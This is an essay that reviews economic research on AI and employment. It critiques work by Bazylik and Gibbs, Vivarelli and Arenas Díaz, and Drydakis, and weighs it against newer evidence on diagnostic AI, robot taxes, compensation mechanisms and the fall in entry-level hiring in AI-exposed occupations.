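It no longer looks safe to assume that non-routine reasoning, such as working out what is wrong in an unusual case, will stay with the doctor. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in Science on October 22, 2026, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical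 emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The cases were simulated, and a specialist might have done better than the generalists.

The rule that firms automate what they can codify held while programmers had to write out every step. Bazylik and Gibbs explain that machine learning removes this condition, because the computer develops its own method from examples, and they expect it to open up cognitive tasks to automation. Despite this, they reassure radiologists. The idea of a job as a bundle of tasks still holds, but the cognitive part of their list needs revising. The manual part has held up better, since a diagnostic system can't clear tables or wash a patient.

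Their prediction about inequality, that AI may make polarization worse, is also in doubt. They cite a study in which AI raised the pay of computer scientists and statisticians who develop it but had no significant effect on other middle- and high-skill workers who use it. Gains for a few workers at the top are hardly evidence of losses in the middle. Lukas Althoff and Hugo Reichardt reach the opposite conclusion with a model summarized in RePEc's *New Economics Papers* (2026). In it, generative AI raises average wages by 21% and substantially reduces wage inequality. All of the reduction in inequality comes from what they call simplification, in which AI lowers the skill that a task requires, so more people can compete for the same jobs.

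Bazylik and Gibbs describe something very similar in their discussion of limitations. They write that once middle-skill workers become relatively cheap, firms have a reason to develop technology that makes them more useful, and that health care providers are already investing in tools that would let nurses and home health aides do some diagnosis. This may be the most useful forecast in the article, though it isn't on the front page. The Microsoft results make it more plausible than it was in 2022.

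### Slower automation and better training

The policy advice begins with research on robots and AI, much of which tries to imitate people and so favors replacing them. It recommends that governments encourage technology that assists workers, particularly in low- and middle-skill jobs. Gibbs's main message in 2017 included this recommendation. The 2022 message omits it and instead gives policymakers "a crucial role in controlling the pace of automation".

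The case for slowing automation is that firms don't bear the losses of the workers they displace. A hypothetical machine that does a $55,000 job for $50,000 a year saves the firm $5,000. If the displaced worker can then earn only $40,000, the worker loses $15,000 and the two together are $10,000 worse off, but the firm still buys the machine. A tax code that favors capital over labor adds to the problem because it can make a machine cheaper for the firm than a worker even when the machine uses more resources.

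Some economists therefore propose a "robot tax" on automation, which could also fund help for the people affected. In the example, a tax of $15,000 a year, equal to the worker's loss, would stop the purchase. It would not stop a much better machine that did the same job for $20,000, since the firm would still save $20,000 after tax. But the government would have to know how much each displaced worker stands to lose, and a flat tax set too high would block good machines along with bad ones. VoxEU's *Don't blame it on the machines*, a column on robots and employment in Europe, suggests that a robot tax would be ineffective and even counterproductive, because robot use goes together with higher productivity.

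Bazylik and Gibbs only report the tax proposal, and they warn against overreacting in the same section. Their main message doesn't mention the tax and is more confident than the text it summarizes. In it they assume that automation is going too fast, but in a bullet point on the same page they write only that incentives "may" push firms too far.

Bazylik and Gibbs recommend that schools and universities teach analytical and social skills together, because employment has grown most in jobs that require both. That evidence dates from 2017, when computers were much weaker at analysis, so the case for teaching social skills now looks stronger than the case for teaching analytical ones.

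They also want governments to help displaced workers retrain, and warn that older people find this hardest. Judging by their titles, none of the 13 key references evaluates a training program. The list omits Matteo Picchio's *Is training effective for older workers?*, which the collection had published in 2021. Some relevant evidence comes from another IZA publication, the IZA Journal of Labor Policy, where Lorenzo Burlon and Montserrat Vilalta-Bufí found that technical progress has two opposing effects on early retirement in the United States. As IZA's *The twofold effect of technical progress on retirement* explains, it encourages people to keep working by raising wages, but also encourages them to retire by making their old skills less valuable. The loss of skills has the larger effect when technical change is small, but higher wages outweigh it when the change is large, possibly because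 older people are then more willing to retrain. If so, training programs for them are most promising where technology is changing fastest.

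## Two articles of 2025 on artificial intelligence and employment

*Innovation and employment in the era of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Marco Vivarelli and Guillermo Arenas Díaz of the Catholic University in Milan, examines how machines affect the number of jobs, whereas Bazylik and Gibbs look at how machines change a job. The article updates a 2015 article by Vivarelli. Fifteen of the 20 key references are new, but the theory goes back to the classical economists, who debated whether the machines of the industrial revolution would cause unemployment.

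### Process and product innovation

Process innovation is a new way of producing the same output, usually with less labor, so its direct effect is to destroy jobs. Product innovation is a new good or service, and it can create whole industries, as the car and the personal computer did. But new products also displace old ones. Smartphones have replaced many cameras, music players and fax machines, along with some of the work of making them. A new product therefore adds jobs overall only if it creates more demand than it takes from older products.

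The same AI algorithm can be a new product for the company that develops it and a new process for the bank that buys it. The company hires data scientists, while the bank needs fewer clerks. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz therefore expect AI to create jobs mainly in the upstream industries that supply the technology and to destroy them mainly in the downstream industries that adopt it.

### Compensation mechanisms and where they fail

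Market responses may restore jobs lost to process innovation, an idea Karl Marx later called the "compensation theory". Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz describe four such responses.

The first is new machinery. Jobs lost at firms that use the machines may reappear at firms that build them. This can't replace all the lost work, because a machine is only worth buying if the labor that goes into it costs less than the labor it saves. Robot makers can also use robots in their own production. And if a firm buys the new machine instead of replacing an old one with the same model, the machine builders may get no extra orders. The authors consider this the most common case.

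The second mechanism, lower prices, depends on competition and on how strongly customers respond. As an illustration, take an industry with 100 workers in which labor is the only cost and wages don't change. A new process reduces the labor needed per unit by 20%. If competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 20% as well. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, employment becomes

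100 × 0.8 × 0.8^(−e)

where the first 0.8 is the labor still needed per unit and the last term is the growth in sales.

| Saving passed on | Elasticity (e) | Price (before = 100) | Output (before = 100) | Workers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.5 | 80 | 112 | 89 |
| All | 1 | 80 | 125 | 100 |
| All | 1.5 | 80 | 140 | 112 |
| Half | 1 | 90 | 111 | 89 |

If firms pass on the whole saving, the industry loses jobs when e is below 1 and gains them when e is above 1. In the last row, firms have enough market power to keep half the saving, and 11 jobs disappear even though customers are as responsive as in the second row. Keeping all 100 workers would then require an e of about 2.1. Pessimism can also weaken the mechanism, because firms that buy the product may put off spending even when it gets cheaper.

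The profits that firms keep can still create jobs through the third mechanism, new investment. This fails if firms hold on to the money, and works only partly if they spend it on equipment that needs few workers.

The fourth mechanism is lower wages. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, wages fall, and firms use more labor and fewer machines. But people who earn less also spend less, and a firm that expects weaker sales may not hire even at the lower wage. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz also list easy substitution between workers and machines among the conditions for full compensation, but it seems to me that this also makes it easier for machines to replace workers in the first place.

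### Robots in firms and in industries

The authors call economic theory "inconclusive" on the total effect, so the question is empirical. Few researchers have tried to measure all the mechanisms at once. A study of Italy and the United States between 1960 and 1988 found that lower prices were the most effective mechanism in both countries. In the United States, technological change went together with higher employment overall, but in Italy the mechanisms didn't make up for the jobs that process innovation destroyed. A study of 21 industrial countries from 1985 to 2009 found that innovation raised unemployment for a time but not in the long run.

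There is much more evidence on individual firms. A statistical review of 27 studies found that growth in sales of new products consistently raises employment. The negative effect of process innovation varied considerably by country, sector and method.

Researchers who compare industries in developed countries have found that robots reduce employment, particularly among low-skilled workers and in services, but most who compare firms have found that robots increase it. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz explain that both findings can be right, because a firm with robots can take business from its rivals.

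Suppose two firms employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 120 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 60. A researcher who follows the first firm sees 20 new jobs, and one who compares the two firms sees a 60-job advantage for robots. But employment in the industry has fallen from 200 to 180. Industry figures therefore deserve more weight in judging how robots affect employment, though they also miss any jobs that cheaper goods create elsewhere in the economy.

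The article cites only a handful of studies on AI itself. One, based on US job advertisements, found no clear effect on employment in industries or occupations exposed to AI, although employers there shifted toward jobs requiring AI skills. Another found moderate job growth in industries that patent AI inventions.

### Support for AI suppliers

The main message recommends supporting the industries that provide AI, "where job creation is more likely", and designing safety nets for people who lose their jobs in the industries that adopt it. The closing section adds training and "fierce antitrust policy" against the large technology companies, with limits on patents and takeovers of start-ups. The antitrust advice follows directly from the price mechanism (see the last row of the table), but the one-pager omits it.

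The one-pager also omits a more awkward point from the limitations section, where Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz write that job gains among AI suppliers appear "limited in magnitude and scope" and that hiring data scientists would hardly make up for the jobs that robots destroy in manufacturing. There may be other reasons to support AI suppliers, but doing so is a weak employment policy, especially for a country that will mostly buy its AI from abroad. The article's own evidence supports putting safety nets ahead of subsidies.

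The division into suppliers and adopters may also be too simple. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied listed US companies in many sectors, including manufacturing, finance and retail. Those that invested more in AI grew faster, mainly because they developed more new products, and the researchers found no sign of process innovation or of higher sales per worker. So a company that adopts AI can also develop new products. Employment also grew faster in the industries that invested more, which suggests that the growth didn't all come from taking business from rivals. But some of the new customers may have come from smaller, unlisted firms, which the sample excludes. Morse and Nain (2026) also find that firms whose innovations draw on AI add jobs, through new processes as well as new products.

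### Nick Drydakis on AI capital

*Artificial intelligence and labor market outcomes* (Drydakis, 2025), published that February, focuses more on which workers gain. Nick Drydakis of Anglia Ruskin University in Cambridge argues that AI creates jobs and raises pay for people with AI capital, his term for a person's knowledge, skills and capabilities in AI technologies, while putting less educated workers at greater risk. His best evidence is his own experiment. He reports that UK job applicants with AI capital had a 22.3-percentage-point higher chance of an interview and 14.4% higher wage prospects.

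*Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (Drydakis, 2024) describes the design. Drydakis recruited four economics students at one English university, two men and two women. In each pair, one had taken a module on AI in business, with 12 lectures and eight seminars, and the other had taken an ordinary business module. The applications were otherwise closely matched on age, ethnicity, grades, hobbies and skills. Between August and December 2022, his team sent both applications from a pair to each of 1,338 firms. The students with the AI module received interview invitations from 52% of the firms and the others from 30%.

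The test is well constructed, and the effect is large for one module and a paragraph in a cover letter. In a pilot, 85 managers rated the two kinds of application about equally good, so the AI training is the most likely reason for the difference. But nearly all the applications were sent before ChatGPT existed, when few economics graduates could mention AI. The advantage probably shrinks as more applicants have such training. It was also concentrated in large firms, and in small and medium-sized ones it was about 11 points for men and 6 for women.

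The wage result is easier to misread because it is based on advertised pay, and no employer offered anyone more money for knowing about AI. Drydakis recorded the pay in the advertisements that listed it and found that the jobs for which the AI students got interviews paid more on average. The difference is 10.5% in the 2024 paper after controls, and 12–13% before them; the 14.4% may come from a later version. The experiment ended at the interview stage, so it can't show who got a job or what they earned, but the one-pager states that people with AI capital "experience greater employment opportunities and higher wages".

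### Three figures checked

Drydakis also cites US evidence from 2010 to 2018. He writes that raising "investments in education and skills related to AI" by one standard deviation increased sales by 19.5% and employment by 18.1%. The numbers are correct, but he misdescribes what was measured. They come from Babina and colleagues, who used résumés to measure the share of a company's employees who work on AI. A company can raise that share by hiring machine-learning engineers without training anybody. The first finding on the one-pager is that investment in AI education and skills has boosted employment. An education minister could reasonably take this as evidence for training programs, which the US study didn't examine.

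The third figure is a forecast that AI could increase global GDP growth by 7%. It matches a well-known 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI would raise the level of global GDP by 7% over about ten years, adding roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Read literally, Drydakis's wording means that the growth rate itself would rise by 7%, for example from 3% to 3.21%. He also cites a "more modest" forecast that AI will raise US total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) by at most 0.66%, which is also a total over ten years.

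In several places the article treats robots as AI. Its claims that AI stabilizes employment in downturns and improves job quality for women rest on a study of 30 Chinese provinces from 2006 to 2020, which measured AI adoption largely by industrial robots. Chatbots, unlike welding robots, do little to reduce the need for physical strength. Drydakis acknowledges under limitations that different measures, including robots, can lead to contradictory conclusions. He also declares that he used four of his own publications "extensively in all major parts of this article". The collection's rules permit this, but the evidence on AI capital therefore comes largely from the economist who coined the term.

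His advice includes more public research on AI, training in technical and social skills, and stronger social security, with unemployment insurance and public jobs for people whom AI displaces. These proposals are sensible, but the main message contains none of them. Its only advice to policymakers is to maximize the benefits of AI and mitigate its adverse effects, which is hardly more specific than the ChatGPT page that Hamermesh rejected.

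### Generative AI, productivity and jobs

Neither article has much on generative AI, and research on it has grown quickly since. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, IZA Discussion Paper 18521) reports that 43% of US workers and 32% of workers in six European countries used generative AI in their jobs in early 2026. In Europe, industries with a ten-point higher rate of AI adoption among firms had about two to five percentage points more productivity growth up to 2024. The US pattern is similar. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the growth.

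They found no clear link with employment. If output per worker rises while the number of workers stays the same, total output must rise too, so these industries look a little like the second row of the table, where compensation is complete. This gives some support to Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz's mechanisms and is evidence against large job losses among adopters so far. But all the European employment estimates since 2019 are negative, even if none is statistically significant, so a moderate loss remains possible.

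*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzes US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. It grew by about 10% in the other three fifths, so the exposed group is about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Total employment in the sample grew by 6% despite this decline, and older workers show no comparable gap.

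Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which fits job-destroying process innovation. Base pay has hardly changed, so the wage mechanism doesn't seem to be restoring these jobs. So far, experience seems to protect people better than education does. Exposed jobs are more likely than others to require a degree, which fits poorly with Drydakis's warning about low-skilled, routine employees.

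Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this an effect of AI. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points, but it falls to nine and becomes barely significant once they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates. The control could also be removing part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

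The best evidence against blaming AI comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly government records up to December 2024. Chatbot users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of comparable non-users, and the data rule out an average effect on earnings above 2%. Early-career jobs declined in exposed Danish occupations too, but firms that adopted AI didn't drive the decline.

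The two studies are less contradictory than they look. The American study compares occupations, while the Danish study compares adopters with non-adopters. The Danish method will find no difference between firms if every employer in an occupation hires fewer juniors, whether because they expect AI to do the work or because of high interest rates or a glut of graduates. The Danish data also end in 2024, so they can't show what happened afterward. In the American data, the gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since.

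*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds that unemployment among recent US graduates didn't spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, even when counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one. This is reassuring about mass unemployment, but unemployment figures don't count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop. Overall, I think the evidence supports a decline in entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI, with AI as a plausible but unproven cause.

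It also complicates one of the more hopeful findings on Drydakis's one-pager, that AI makes less experienced employees more productive. Most experiments support that finding. In one that Bick and colleagues cite, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, and the less experienced agents gained the most. But if each beginner can do more work, an employer may need fewer beginners, unless lower prices attract enough new customers.

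His concern that AI will worsen income inequality has become more doubtful. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) uses a model to project that low earners will gain more from generative AI than high earners. In the model, workers benefit on average from moderate exposure to AI but are harmed by high exposure. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less so, which supports Drydakis's advice to teach social skills but not his advice to teach analytical ones. However, the model covers only wages, so it leaves out the income of people who own AI, which was Freeman's main concern.

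The case for AI training is also weaker than Drydakis suggests. Bick and colleagues found that workers use AI much more when their employer encourages it. Among those who received neither training nor tools, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged them and 10% if not. Training made no difference to use once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools. Training may still make people better at using AI or help them find a job, but a government that mainly wants more workers to use AI would probably do better to start by persuading managers to encourage it.
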